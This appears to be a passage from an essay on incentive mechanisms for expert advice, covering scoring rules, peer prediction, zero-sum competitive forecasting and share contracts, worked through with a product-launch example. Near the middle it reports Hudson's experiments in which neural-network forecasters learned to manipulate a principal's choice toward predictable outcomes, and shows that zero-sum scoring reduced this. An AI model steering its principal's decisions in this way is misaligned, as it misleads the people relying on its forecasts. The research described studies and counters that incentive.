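Now suppose that Expert 1 knows only about line 1 and Expert 2 only about line 2, and that the quality of one line is independent of the quality of the other. Each expert predicts that his colleague's signal is favourable with probability 1/2, whatever his own signal. The company learns nothing from either prediction, so it can do no better than pick a line at random, which succeeds half the time. If it knew both signals, it could pick a line with a favourable signal whenever there was one, and would succeed with probability 7/12. Shares would give the experts a reason to reveal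 their signals, because a better choice makes the shares more valuable.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which examines the use of language models for research in economic theory, describes an attempt that failed for this reason. One of its methods produced a peer-prediction payment intended to reward honest grading. The payment compared each grader's report with a statistic that was independent, by construction, of what that grader had observed. An internal reviewer rejected the scheme because no payment based on such a statistic can reward honesty. The principal has to score an expert on something the expert can't influence but his evidence helps predict.

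Predictions can also fail when the experts' evidence is related. Suppose Expert 1's good test results sometimes come with a manufacturing flaw, which is unrelated to demand. He puts the probability of strong demand at 0.7 whether or not he has found the flaw. Without the flaw, a launch is worth 6 million if demand is strong. With the flaw, a launch succeeds with probability 0.1 and is worth 1 million, so the firm should license the product for 4 million instead.

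A firm that hears 0.7 can't tell which case it is in. If half of all good tests come with the flaw, launching into strong demand is worth 3.5 million on average. The firm therefore always licenses, and loses 2 million whenever the product is sound and demand is strong. It could ask Expert 1 about the flaw, but his answer wouldn't affect his evidence score, whereas he would want the firm to know if he owned shares.

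Frongillo and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If a principal scores an expert only against one sample that she has drawn, no payment can elicit more than his probabilities for that sample. She can then merge the experts' evidence perfectly only if any two bodies of evidence that lead to the same prediction would still do so after the same further evidence was added to each.

Their example is a coin of unknown bias. Bob says the next flip will be heads with probability 1/2, and Carol says 10/11. Suppose every bias was equally likely at the outset, and Carol has seen 19 heads and one tail. If Bob has seen no flips, his answer adds nothing and the combined probability of heads is 0.91. If he has seen 1,000 flips, half of them heads, the combined probability is 0.51. Bob predicts 1/2 in both cases, so someone deciding how much to stake on heads can't tell from his prediction which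 probability to use.

The principal can solve this problem by adding a second flip and also asking Bob for the probability that her two flips will match. If he has seen nothing, the honest answer is 2/3, because the coin may well be heavily biased. If he has seen 1,000 flips, it is 0.5005. Frongillo and colleagues pay him a logarithmic score for his answer to the original question and a Brier score for his answer about the match. The principal can work out from the two answers how much evidence he has.

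More questions about demand wouldn't help the firm in the same way, because the flaw has nothing to do with demand. The firm would have to ask Expert 1 to predict something the flaw affects, such as the findings of a second engineer.

### Beliefs that determine preferences

Economists found a similar limit when studying how sellers can learn what buyers will pay. In the 1980s Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that when buyers' private information is correlated, a seller can in theory learn each buyer's valuation and charge almost that much. A buyer who values an object highly will usually think others are more likely to value it highly too. The seller can therefore offer each buyer a choice of bets on what the others will report, and infer the buyer's beliefs, and from them his valuation, from the bet he chooses.

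Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, illustrates the method with two people who might jointly pay for a public good. Each values it at either 0 or 1, and believes that the other has the same valuation as he does with probability 2/3. For any large amount λ, the organizer can offer this choice:

- a bet that pays λ if the other person's valuation is 0 and costs 2λ if it is 1;
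- a bet that pays λ if the other person's valuation is 1 and costs 2λ if it is 0.

Someone with a valuation of 0 expects to break even on the first bet and to lose λ on the second. Someone with a valuation of 1 expects the reverse. Each person therefore does best by choosing the bet that matches his belief, just as he would do best by reporting honestly under a proper scoring rule in peer prediction. On average, the organizer pays nothing to learn both valuations.

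Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* that even an arbitrarily small correlation can be enough for such results. They regard this as a sign of fragility and study an auction in which the bidders' information is independent. According to Neeman, earlier critics objected that the bets must grow without limit as the correlation shrinks. People who dislike risk or have little money won't accept such bets, and large payments that depend on other people's reports invite collusion. The experts' payments grow in the same way in the last column of the table above.

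Neeman's own objection applies even if the participants are risk-neutral, rich and unable to collude. He adds a third kind of person, who values the public good at 0 but has the same beliefs about others as someone who values it at 1. These two people agree on the value of every bet on other people's reports, so such bets can't be used to tell them apart. The method works only if beliefs determine preferences, meaning that people with the same beliefs about others always have the same valuation.

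The experts in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model have no preferences of their own about the action, so the corresponding condition is that an expert's beliefs about his colleagues' evidence determine what his own evidence implies about the actions. This holds in the original example, because Expert 1 predicts 0.7 only after good tests and 0.3 only after bad ones. It fails with the manufacturing flaw, because the flaw changes what a launch is worth without changing his prediction of demand.

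It is hard to say how often the condition holds in practice. Neeman notes that in the standard models with finitely many types, the condition fails only by coincidence, because those models derive a person's beliefs from his valuation. But he also cites an argument by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris that an arbitrarily small change to any such model can make the condition fail. The change gives each type a tiny chance of having a different valuation but the same beliefs.

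But a small violation may do little damage. If only one good test in a hundred came with the flaw, the firm would launch whenever it heard 0.7 and demand was strong. It would lose 3 million when the flaw was present, or 0.03 million on average. Neeman likewise finds that the inefficiency in his two-person example shrinks to zero as the third kind of person becomes rarer. The damage to the principal depends on how much useful evidence has no bearing on what the experts predict.

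Oesterheld and Conitzer's results about several experts are set in a generic information structure, where an expert's evidence could support any combination of beliefs about his colleagues' evidence and about the actions. We therefore can't infer anything definite about an action's worth from his evidence prediction alone.

### What the principal must already know

Even if the predictions reveal all the evidence, the principal still has to use it to choose an action. Suppose both experts predict 0.7, so the firm infers good tests and strong demand. To infer this, the firm needs to know how often the two occur together. To decide whether to launch, it also needs to know the probability that a launch then succeeds, which is 0.6. If it believed the probability was 0.35, it would value a launch at 3.5 million and license the product instead. An expert paid only for his evidence prediction would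 gain nothing by correcting this mistake.

The principal also needs to know how accurate the signals are. In Wang and Pfeiffer's example, a forecast of 5/9 means that a line succeeds with probability 2/3 if the company's signal is right two times in three. A company that wrongly thought its signal was right three times in four would calculate a probability of 0.61 from the same forecast. If success were worth 10 million and a safe alternative 6.4 million, the company would choose the alternative, even though the line's expected value was about 6.7 million.

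Miller and colleagues assume that the office knows both the prior and the accuracy of the raters' signals, and they discuss how to estimate these from past reviews. There are enough product reviews for this, but a firm may decide on a launch only once in several years. Frongillo and colleagues also assume a known prior, and warn that their method appears to offer no guarantees if the model is slightly wrong. They therefore prefer to ask for quantities that mean something under any model. In an example about counting birds, they ask each observer to predict the average count and the average squared count.

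*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, relaxes the assumption that everyone shares one prior. If each expert's prior is drawn independently from the same distribution, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and enough experts to score them. The guarantee requires slightly more than twice as many of each to halve the most that anyone could expect to gain by lying, and a firm with two consultants is far too small to benefit from it.

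Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme requires less of the principal, because the experts apply the prior themselves when they write their plans. The firm could instead ask them for the success probabilities and do the calculation itself, but scoring those probabilities with a Brier score would again favour predictable actions.

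## Can any payment reward more than the recommendation's expected value?

A firm that launches a product would like to know more than the launch's expected value. For example, the chance of failure affects how much cash the firm should keep in reserve. The firm can't strictly reward a single expert for predicting this chance without risking a bad recommendation. With several experts, it might hope to do better by checking their reports against one another.

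### Why more experts don't remove the limit

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 6.1 applies to any procedure for consulting experts, such as an auction or a discussion in several rounds, that has an equilibrium in which the principal always takes the best action given all the evidence. In that equilibrium, an expert's payment depends on his beliefs, the others' evidence and the outcome. According to the theorem, if the information structure is generic, this payment is a proper decision scoring rule. It can therefore strictly reward his prediction of the others' evidence, his recommendation and the recommendation's expected value, but generally nothing else about the outcome.

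The reasoning resembles the revelation principle in economics. An expert can always behave as he would if he had seen different evidence. The principal then takes the action that would be best given that evidence and pays the expert accordingly. In equilibrium, the expert can't gain from this pretence.

Now suppose the expert wants to recommend an inferior action and attach some outcome prediction to it. In a generic information structure, some evidence would make this action the best one and this prediction the honest one. His false report earns the same payment as pretending to have seen that evidence, which we already know doesn't earn him more than honesty. Honest reports therefore earn him the most, so the rule is proper.

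An information structure is generic for an expert if his evidence could lead him to any probabilities for the others' evidence and, for each action and each set of evidence the others might hold, to any probabilities for the outcomes. The firm's example isn't generic, because Expert 1's tests have only two possible results. If the firm were sure of this, it could pay him the Brier score for his outcome prediction plus a share of 0.25 per million. With good tests and strong demand, this share is just enough to make him recommend the launch. In the other three cases, the licence is both better and more predictable. He would therefore recommend the right action every time, and the firm would also strictly reward his full outcome prediction.

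But if the tests could also have led him to a success probability of 0.59, the share would be too small. He would recommend the licence, and the firm would lose 1.9 million on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that genericity is an extreme assumption, since experts can usually rule out some absurd claims by their colleagues, but they still consider the theorem a useful model. Ruling out absurd claims may not help the firm much, because the limit for a single expert comes from close calls between two actions, and a firm can seldom be sure that its experts will never face one.

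To get around the theorem, the firm must either find a situation that isn't generic or give up on always taking the best action given all the evidence.

### An expert whom nobody can overrule

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Example 6 has two experts, whom we can call the insider and the analyst. The insider has a 50% chance of learning which action is best and otherwise learns nothing. The analyst always knows the outcome probabilities for every action.

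If the insider recommends an action, the principal takes it and pays him a share. She pays the analyst the Brier score for predicting the outcome of that action. If the insider makes no recommendation, she follows the analyst's advice and pays the analyst according to a proper decision scoring rule.

The analyst can't use his outcome prediction to steer the principal towards a predictable action, because whenever she pays him the Brier score, the insider has already determined what she will do. This situation isn't generic, because once the insider has named the best action, nothing the analyst knows could show that another is better.

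The example doesn't specify what the insider earns when he makes no recommendation, but he needs to keep his share in that case too. Suppose a launch is worth 6 million and a licence 4 million, and his share pays 0.1 per million. If he earned nothing by staying silent, an uninformed insider would still recommend one of the two and collect at least 0.4. If he keeps his share, he does better to stay silent and let the analyst choose the launch, which earns him 0.6.

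Most advice doesn't settle the decision, but a lawyer could similarly establish that only one of the firm's options is legal. The firm could then safely score its other experts on the outcome of that option.

### Dividing the roles

The firm can also create such a situation by deciding in advance whose recommendation it will follow. One expert recommends an action and receives a share. A second expert hears the recommendation once it is final, predicts its outcome and is paid by the Brier score. The firm gets an honest recommendation and an honest prediction of every possible outcome.

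The same separation makes it safe to score evidence predictions. The second expert can't affect the action, so he can't raise his score by making the outcome more predictable. The two experts don't need the same information or even the same prior.

But the firm chooses an action without using what the second expert knows. Suppose Expert 1 recommends and Expert 2, who knows the demand, only predicts. After good tests, Expert 1 can't make his advice depend on demand, so he recommends a launch, which is worth 4.8 million on average. The plan that uses both experts' evidence is worth 5.4 million. After bad tests, the licence is the right choice whatever the demand. Dividing the roles this way therefore costs the firm 0.3 million on average over good and bad tests.

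The firm would do better by swapping the roles. If Expert 2 sees strong demand, he recommends a launch, which is worth 5.1 million on average instead of 5.4 million. If he sees weak demand, the licence is right whatever the tests showed. The average cost falls to 0.15 million.

Theorem 6.1 doesn't rule out this scheme, because the theorem applies only to procedures that lead to the best action given everyone's evidence. Dividing the roles doesn't lead to that action when the predictor knows something that should change the decision.

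Asking the predictor for his evidence first would bring back the original problem. Suppose Expert 2 reports demand, Expert 1 makes a recommendation, and Expert 2 then predicts its outcome for a Brier score. If demand is strong and Expert 2 admits it, good tests will lead to a launch, and his expected score will be 0.52. If he instead claims demand is weak, the firm will license the product and he will score 1 for certain.

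The predictor can safely see everything the recommender reported, and the firm can pay him for how much he improves on the recommender's own outcome prediction. The firm could also use Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme to pay every expert who knows something relevant to the choice, and hire a separate forecaster to predict the outcome. This would suit a forecaster who knows how widely the results of launches vary but not whether this launch is a good idea.

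### Testing every action at random

In work that first appeared in 2011, extended in 2014, Chen and colleagues drop the requirement that the principal always take the best action. Experts predict the outcome of every action, and the principal then chooses an action at random. She can make the best action very likely, but every action must have some chance of being chosen. She scores the prediction for the action she takes and divides the score by the probability she gave that action.

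If she takes action a with probability φ(a), and an expert's prediction for it has an expected score of S(a), he expects

Σ φ(a) × S(a)/φ(a) = Σ S(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert expects the same total as if the principal could try every action and score every prediction. He therefore gains nothing by making one action more likely than another. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant never grades, but they have reason to prepare for all of them if he might grade any one and divides its mark by the chance of choosing it.

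They also prove that, in a market, the principal must give every action a positive probability, because traders lose nothing by misreporting the outcome of an action she never takes. There are exceptions with a single expert, but after an arbitrarily small change in his forecast, she must again give every action a positive probability.

Suppose the tests are good but demand is weak, so the firm should license the product for 4 million instead of launching it for an average of 2 million. If it launches with probability 0.05 anyway, it loses 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 million on average. It also multiplies any score for the launch by 20.

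An honest expert gives the launch a success probability of 0.2. His Brier score is −0.28 if the launch succeeds and 0.92 if it fails. In 19 cases out of 20, he receives 1.05 for correctly predicting the outcome of a licence. In the remaining case, he receives 18.4 if the launch fails and owes 5.6 if it succeeds. The standard deviation of his pay is about 3.5, compared with 0.48 if the firm could observe and score both actions.

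| Probability of launching | Score multiplied by | Firm's average loss (millions) | Expert owes if the launch succeeds | Standard deviation of his pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 | 28 | 8.2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 280 | 26.3 |

The firm can reduce its loss by launching less often, but the expert's pay then varies more. Adding a constant to the scores can reduce the variance, but with a launch probability of 0.05, the variance is always at least 20 times what it would be if the firm could score both actions. A risk-neutral expert wouldn't mind, but one who dislikes risk might distort his report or refuse the contract, and one with little money couldn't pay what he owed.

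The firm also has to keep its promise to run the lottery, even though it has good reason not to once the experts have convinced it that a launch is a bad idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this promise may not be credible. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probability with which they choose each action.

In return, the firm gets honest predictions of every outcome of every action. It can also collect them in a market. Chen and colleagues expect such a market to combine everyone's information if what traders know about one action gives them no information about the others. They leave the other cases open.

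Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel conclude in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* that manipulation, the danger that randomizing guards against, may matter less in practice than the theory suggests.

### Experts who compete with each other

Hudson still lets the principal take the action she likes best, but makes the experts compete. At least two experts each predict the outcome of every action she could take. After she acts, each expert receives his own score for the action taken minus the average of the others' scores, so the payments add up to zero. The work is mainly about predictive AI systems, but the mechanism applies to any forecasters.

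Hudson gives the example of a hospital deciding whether to give a type of patient extra care. These patients die with probability 0.9 without it and 0.2 with it. A single forecaster paid by the Brier score would expect 0.82 from an honest prediction if the hospital withheld the care, but only 0.68 if it gave the care. He would therefore claim that extra care raises mortality above 0.9, and the hospital would withhold it.

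Now suppose two forecasters both know the true probabilities. If both are honest, each expects a payment of zero whatever the hospital does, because their scores are always equal. Making the outcome more predictable would raise both scores by the same amount, so neither would gain.

The hospital also needs a way to choose when they disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes whichever forecast makes an action look better. Two kinds of joint lie then fail:

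- Both forecasters claim that patients who get extra care die with probability 0.95. One of them can switch to the honest 0.2. The hospital believes him and gives the care, and he beats his rival by 2 × 0.75² = 1.125.
- Both claim that a useless treatment cuts mortality to 0.1, when patients who receive it in fact die with probability 0.9. One of them can switch to the honest 0.9. The hospital still believes the other and gives the treatment, and the honest forecaster wins by 2 × 0.8² = 1.28.

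Hudson's Theorem 2 generalizes this. With two or more forecasters, honesty is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the principal takes her most preferred action and all the forecasters predict its outcome honestly. They have no strict incentive to be honest about the actions she doesn't take, but if a forecaster misreports one of them by too much, a rival can exaggerate that action's merits just enough to get the principal to take it, and then outscore him with a less inaccurate forecast.

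The principal may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast. Hudson considers several other rules for choosing:

- **Averaging the forecasts.** This works with two forecasters if the principal maximizes expected value. With more, bad equilibria can appear. Suppose four forecasters all tell the firm that a launch is certain to fail, when it would succeed with probability 0.6. If one of them changes his forecasts, he can raise the launch's average value to at most 2.5 million and lower the licence's to no less than 3 million. The firm still licenses the product, so he gains nothing. In the 2024 version of the paper, Hudson shows that the problem disappears if forecasters can change their reports as a group, or if the principal sometimes leaves one of them out of the average at random.
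- **Following one forecaster at random.** This works with any number of forecasters from two upwards.
- **Taking an action they disagree about, if there is one.** This strictly rewards honesty about every action. But if the forecasts contain even slight errors, the principal ends up choosing without regard to what she prefers.

The principal can also randomize among only the actions she finds acceptable and still strictly reward honest predictions for all of them. Chen and colleagues' method would require her to sometimes take disastrous actions.

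The principal can also handle long lists of actions by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking which half to keep, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions. Or she can ask a forecaster which action she will choose, then make a single comparison between that action and all the rest.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum scores of this form can give these incentives for every principal with consistent preferences. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike instead of paying more for the ones the principal values. Shares aren't symmetric, so the result doesn't apply to them.

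Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks to predict outcomes in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training rewarded networks for influencing the choice of action as well as for accuracy. Networks that received an ordinary score became very accurate about the action taken but less accurate about the other actions, and the simulated principal's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, overall accuracy and the principal's results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate.

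### What the competing experts must know

Hudson's mechanism strictly rewards a full outcome prediction while the principal always takes the best action. Theorem 6.1 rules this out in a generic information structure, where one forecaster's evidence could imply anything at all even once we know what another has seen. Hudson's setting isn't generic, because every forecaster is assumed to know the true outcome probabilities for every action, so a second forecaster's evidence can't imply anything different from the first's.

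Honesty can fail when the experts know different things. Suppose Expert 1's tests show that a launch will succeed with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the two results were equally likely beforehand. Expert 2 hasn't seen the tests, so he says 0.5. Both know that a licence brings in 4 million. The firm averages their forecasts.

If the tests show 0.1 and Expert 1 reports 0.1, the average is 0.3, so the firm licenses the product and both experts earn zero. If he reports 0.31 instead, the average rises to 0.405 and the firm launches. His forecast is off by 0.21 and Expert 2's by 0.4, so Expert 1 expects to win 2 × (0.4² − 0.21²), or about 0.23. The firm gets a launch worth 1 million instead of a licence worth 4 million.

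A single expert paid by a Brier score prefers actions that are easy to predict, while an expert in a zero-sum contest prefers actions he understands better than his rival does. He also has a reason to withhold his evidence, because a rival who learned it would forecast just as accurately. Believing the more favourable forecast would not have helped the firm either. Even if both experts were honest, it would have launched because Expert 2 forecast 0.5.

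Hudson leaves unequal information to future work and considers it less of a concern when both forecasts come from the same AI model. In some of the experiments, the two forecasts differed because the training randomly switched off parts of the network each time. The zero-sum scores still worked, but the differences came from random noise, not from evidence that only one forecaster had. The assumption of equal information fails for a firm that hires a geologist and an accountant because they know different things.

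### Does the principal have to spell out what she values?

Hudson objects to shares mainly because the principal has to specify how much each outcome is worth to her, which is often difficult. Joint scoring needs only the forecasts and the outcome.

But a principal who pays with shares can wait and value only the outcome that occurs, rather than write down her values in advance. She can also choose the action herself, after asking one expert to predict the outcomes of every action. She then calculates the expected value m that his prediction implies for the action she chose. When she sees the outcome, she judges its value y and pays him 2my − m², as in Chen and Kash's rule. An expert who has no idea what she values then has a reason to get the whole prediction right, because any part of it might affect m.

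Joint scoring may demand more judgement of her. Before she acts, she has to compare full sets of probabilities over everything that might happen, which is usually harder than judging one result afterwards. She has good reason to make the choice herself, since a person who sees the possible consequences before choosing may be less likely than a formula to overlook a bad one. But she can do that under either method, so it doesn't favour joint scoring.

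This reply does not answer two of Hudson's points. The first is that an outcome may change what the principal values or her ability to report her values. A consultant paid according to the principal's later satisfaction could recommend a project that makes her easier to please. Joint scoring avoids this problem as long as the principal can still tell which outcome occurred.

The second is that joint scoring works for principals who don't maximize expected value. No payment to a single expert could strictly reward him for telling the minister to toss a coin between two towns. Under joint scoring, the minister can list the coin toss as a third action and compare it with the other two. Two forecasters with the same information would have no reason to steer the minister away from the coin toss.

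## What do these payments lead experts to find out?

In all the proofs so far, Expert 1 already has his test results, and the only question is whether he reports them honestly. But he first had to decide what to investigate, and his pay affects that decision too. The separation between the score and the share applies only to how he reports evidence he already has, so it doesn't ensure that he looks for evidence the firm can use.

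### The reward for learning a colleague's evidence

Suppose Expert 1 has good test results and, before reporting, privately learns what Expert 2's market study found. He can now predict the finding with certainty, so his expected evidence score rises from 0.58 million to 1 million, a gain of 0.42 million. The firm gains nothing, because Expert 2 was going to report the finding anyway and Expert 1's plan already covered both possibilities. (Oesterheld and Conitzer don't work through this case. The firm's figures here and below are illustrations.)

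Research that raises the firm's expected value by 1 million earns Expert 1 only 0.1 million through his share. If that research doesn't also improve his prediction of demand, he would prefer it to looking at Expert 2's files only if it were worth more than 4.2 million to the firm.

Some research is valuable to the firm but doesn't improve the expert's prediction. By the lemma in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, better information raises the expected score only if it changes the expert's probabilities for what he is predicting. The manufacturing flaw, for example, is unrelated to demand. If half of all good tests come with the flaw, checking for it lets the firm launch when the product is sound and demand is strong, instead of always licensing. The check is worth 0.7 million to the firm but earns Expert 1 0.07 million, all of it from his share.

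An expert can also learn a colleague's evidence instead of doing useful research. In the earlier case without the flaw, suppose Expert 1 hasn't yet run his tests, which would cost him 0.04 million. If he skips them, he tells the firm so.

| What Expert 1 does | Gain in evidence score | Gain in share | Gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Learns Expert 2's finding | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
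| Runs the tests after learning the finding | 0 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

Normally the tests earn him 0.095 million, so he runs them. Once he knows what Expert 2 found, they can no longer improve his score. He would then earn only 0.015 million from tests that cost him 0.04 million, so he skips them, and the firm loses information worth 0.15 million.

Experts may also avoid the work. Expert 2 could skip the market study and report whatever a trade magazine printed about demand, and Expert 1 could read the same magazine to predict his report. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that peer prediction can't rule out such equilibria when people can coordinate on signals that take little effort to get. They suggest comparing each person's report with a trusted evaluation some of the time, and otherwise paying a fixed reward. This gave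 stronger guarantees than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms and needed fewer trusted evaluations.

### Giving the evidence score less weight

The firm should keep Expert 2's files locked. It could also multiply the evidence score by a number below 1, so that an expert gains less by reading the files. If it cuts the score to a tenth, an expert who hasn't run his tests gains only 0.05 million by learning the finding.

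But the tests then earn him only 0.008 million from the score and 0.015 million from the share, which no longer covers their cost. If the firm wants the tests and keeps the share at 0.1, it has to keep at least 31% of the original score. It could instead raise the share to about 0.21 with a tenth of the score, or 0.27 with no score.

With a smaller score, an expert also loses less by misstating the probability, which matters most to a principal who infers the experts' evidence from their predictions.

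Miller and colleagues instead scale the scores up until they cover the raters' effort. That suits a website that wants its raters to try the product. But in the firm's case, larger scores make the tests and the files more attractive by the same proportion.

The firm could instead change the shape of the scoring rule. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper rule that gives an expert the most to gain from effort when payments must stay within fixed limits. For a single quantity, such as the chance of strong demand, the best rule amounts to a bet on whether the quantity lies above or below its prior average.

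Suppose the firm pays Expert 1 a score of 1 if he correctly names Expert 2's finding and 0 otherwise. The tests raise his chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.7, so they raise his expected score by 0.2. With a Brier score scaled to the same range, they would raise it by only 0.04. Learning the finding itself pays 2.5 times as much as the tests under this bet, compared with about 6 times under the Brier score. However, the firm no longer learns his exact probability, because the bet is proper but not strictly proper.

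### Payments that favour irrelevant research

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, cite the more general result that only linear payments, such as Expert 1's fixed share, both reward an honest recommendation of the best action and never lead the expert to prefer evidence that is irrelevant to the decision over evidence that is relevant.

The proof is credited to a 2019 manuscript, *Eliciting information for decision making from individual and multiple experts*. The fuller version of *Decision Scoring Rules* doesn't contain it, and a search turned up no copy of the manuscript. Even without the proof, we can see why other payments cause trouble. Under any proper rule, an honest expert's expected pay is a convex function of his beliefs. New information may move those beliefs up or down, but their average stays the same. If the function curves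 upward, the possible increases in his expected pay outweigh the decreases, so he gains on average even when the information never changes the action.

The sale of shares at a rising price has this defect. It pays an honest expert 0.005 times the square of the recommended action's expected value. Suppose everyone knows that demand is strong, so a launch succeeds with probability 0.6 and a licence brings in 4 million. The expert has time for one of two studies:

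- A customer trial will show, with probability 0.2, that a launch is certain to succeed. Otherwise it will show a success probability of 0.5. The firm should launch either way.
- A review of regulations will show, with probability 0.2, that a launch would succeed with probability only 0.3, so the firm should license. Otherwise it will show a success probability of 0.675.

| Study | Gain to the firm | Expert's gain with rising prices | Expert's gain with a fixed share of 0.1 |
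|---|---|---|---|
| Customer trial | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Review of regulations | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.020 |

The rising price leads him to choose the useless trial. A fixed share leads him to choose the review, since the share pays more only if the firm makes a better decision. But the rising price was meant to reward him for honestly reporting the launch's expected value, and a fixed share doesn't do that. The Brier score for evidence is also curved, so it rewards Expert 1 for learning what Expert 2 will report anyway.

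### Why the firm can't pay for changing its mind

The firm might want to pay each expert by how much his report changes the firm's beliefs. Prediction markets that pay traders for improving the forecast do something like this. A trader who agrees with the market earns nothing, while one who believes a probability is 0.1 and moves it there from 0.5 expects to earn 0.32 under the Brier score.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that payments for advice can't work this way if the information structure is generic. If two pieces of evidence give an expert the same probabilities for the others' evidence and the same Arrow–Debreu means (the values weighted by those probabilities), he must expect the same pay for honestly reporting either. This follows from their earlier results, because an honest expert's expected pay under a proper rule depends only on those probabilities and means.

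Suppose the firm plans to launch if demand is strong and license otherwise. Expert 1 might find one of two things:

- The plan is right. With strong demand a launch is worth 6 million, and with weak demand a licence is worth 4 million.
- A launch would certainly fail, but another company would pay 6 million for a licence if demand is strong and 4 million if it is weak.

In both cases he gives strong demand a probability of 0.7, and his means are 4.2 and 1.2. With the Brier score and a share of 0.1, he expects a payment of 1.12 million either way. Yet the first finding changes nothing, while the second keeps the firm from a worthless launch and is worth 4.2 million on average.

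A bonus for surprising reports would again give experts a reason to recommend worse actions. If the firm offered Expert 1 an extra 0.1 million for changing its decision, he would gain by recommending the unexpected action whenever it was less than 1 million worse for the firm.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a rule that strictly rewards honesty also has to pay experts whose evidence turns out to be worthless to the principal.

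### Paying for value judged beforehand

The only solution they see is to judge the value of an expert's information before he reports. The principal estimates how much she would pay to learn what he will find, and sets his shares or a fixed reward in proportion. His report can't change this amount, so he has no reason to exaggerate. If she judges his information worthless, she can pay him nothing, but he then has no strict incentives.

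She can judge the value of each expert's information on its own, or on top of what the others will tell her. The two can differ a great deal. Before anyone knows the test results or the demand, the firm's best choices are worth:

| What the firm will learn | Expected value (millions) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.00 |
| Test results only | 4.40 |
| Demand only | 4.55 |
| Both | 4.70 |

On their own, the tests are worth 0.40 million and the market study 0.55 million, but together they improve the decision by only 0.70 million. The tests add 0.15 million if the firm already has the market study, and the market study adds 0.30 million if it already has the tests. If the firm paid each expert what his information is worth on its own, it would pay 0.95 million for information worth 0.70 million.

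A fixed reward also has to depend on the expert doing the work. If the firm can't tell whether Expert 1 ran his tests, he can take the money and invent the results. Shares give him some reason to run them, but the firm needs to know his costs to decide how many shares are enough. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* finds that a principal can likewise use a strictly proper scoring rule to get the right amount of research, but she must know a lot about the expert's costs. The paper presents this as an argument for employing experts in-house.

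*Brave New Data* (2026) studies a buyer who pays an expert bonuses for finding evidence. The expert starts with a private opinion about which state of the world is more likely. Any evidence for the less likely state would change the buyer's decision, but the expert has less reason to look for it because he will probably not find any. The buyer should also value evidence only by how much it improves on the opinion the expert could have given her without searching.

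According to *Buying Opinions* (2022), a principal who knows enough can do as well as if she controlled a risk-neutral expert's research herself, provided that she doesn't ask him to learn too much, his cost of learning is low enough, or she can impose large enough penalties.

### Equal shares when costs are unknown

*Minimum-Regret Contracts* starts from the opposite case, where the principal doesn't know what her experts can investigate, what it would cost them or what they end up spending. Each expert can choose one investigation or do nothing for free. The experts know one another's options and costs. The principal takes the best action according to their joint report and can't tell who contributed what.

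She compares her result with the best plan, the set of investigations she would choose if she controlled the experts and knew everything they know. Let v be the plan's expected profit before information costs, and c its total cost. Profit here means the gain over the best action she could take without any evidence, so the firm's licence for 4 million counts as zero. Her regret is

(v − c) − (the profit she expects to keep after paying the experts).

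Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if she gives each of n experts 1/(n + 1) of the profit, her regret is at most n/(n + 1) times v. Under any other payment in their model, her regret can exceed that bound.

With two experts, each gets a third of the profit and the firm keeps a third. Two cases determine the best share. If the information costs nothing, the firm's regret is the profit it gives away. If one expert alone could supply the information, but at a cost slightly above his share of the profit, he won't gather it and the firm loses the whole net gain.

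| Share for each of two experts | Regret if information is free | Regret if it costs slightly too much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20v | 0.90v |
| 0.2 | 0.40v | 0.80v |
| 1/3 | 0.67v | 0.67v |
| 0.4 | 0.80v | 0.60v |

A share of one third minimizes the larger of the two regrets. An expert with a third of the profit investigates only if doing so raises the profit by at least three times his cost. The experts therefore have an equilibrium in which their choices maximize profit minus three times total cost. For the best plan, this quantity is v − 3c, so the equilibrium profit is at least v − 3c and the firm keeps at least v/3 − c. The best plan would have given the firm v − c, so the firm falls short of it by at most 2v/3.

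In the firm's example, suppose the tests cost 0.04 million and the market study costs 0.05 million. If each expert gets a third of the profit, both investigate, because the tests add 0.05 million to Expert 1's pay and the study adds 0.10 million to Expert 2's. The firm keeps 0.23 million of the 0.70 million profit. The best plan is worth 0.61 million after costs, so the firm's regret is about 0.38 million, below the limit of 0.47 million.

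The guarantee gets weaker as the firm hires more experts. With ten experts, it limits regret to 91% of v, while a firm that hired none could regret at most 100% of v.

Earlier work also supported linear payments. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, finds that when a principal knows only some of the actions her agent could take, a linear contract gives her the best worst-case result. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that this result holds under a broad range of assumptions. Carroll considers what the principal earns in the worst case, while Oesterheld and Conitzer consider how far she falls short of the best plan.

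The payments they compare depend only on the joint outcome prediction and the result, so their uniqueness result doesn't show that the firm should drop its evidence score. They say that the limit of n/(n + 1) holds far more widely, even for a principal who knows what evidence her experts can obtain, as long as she has no reliable information about their costs. But knowing what evidence they can obtain could let her use very different payments. For example, she needn't pay an expert who she knows can't find anything useful.

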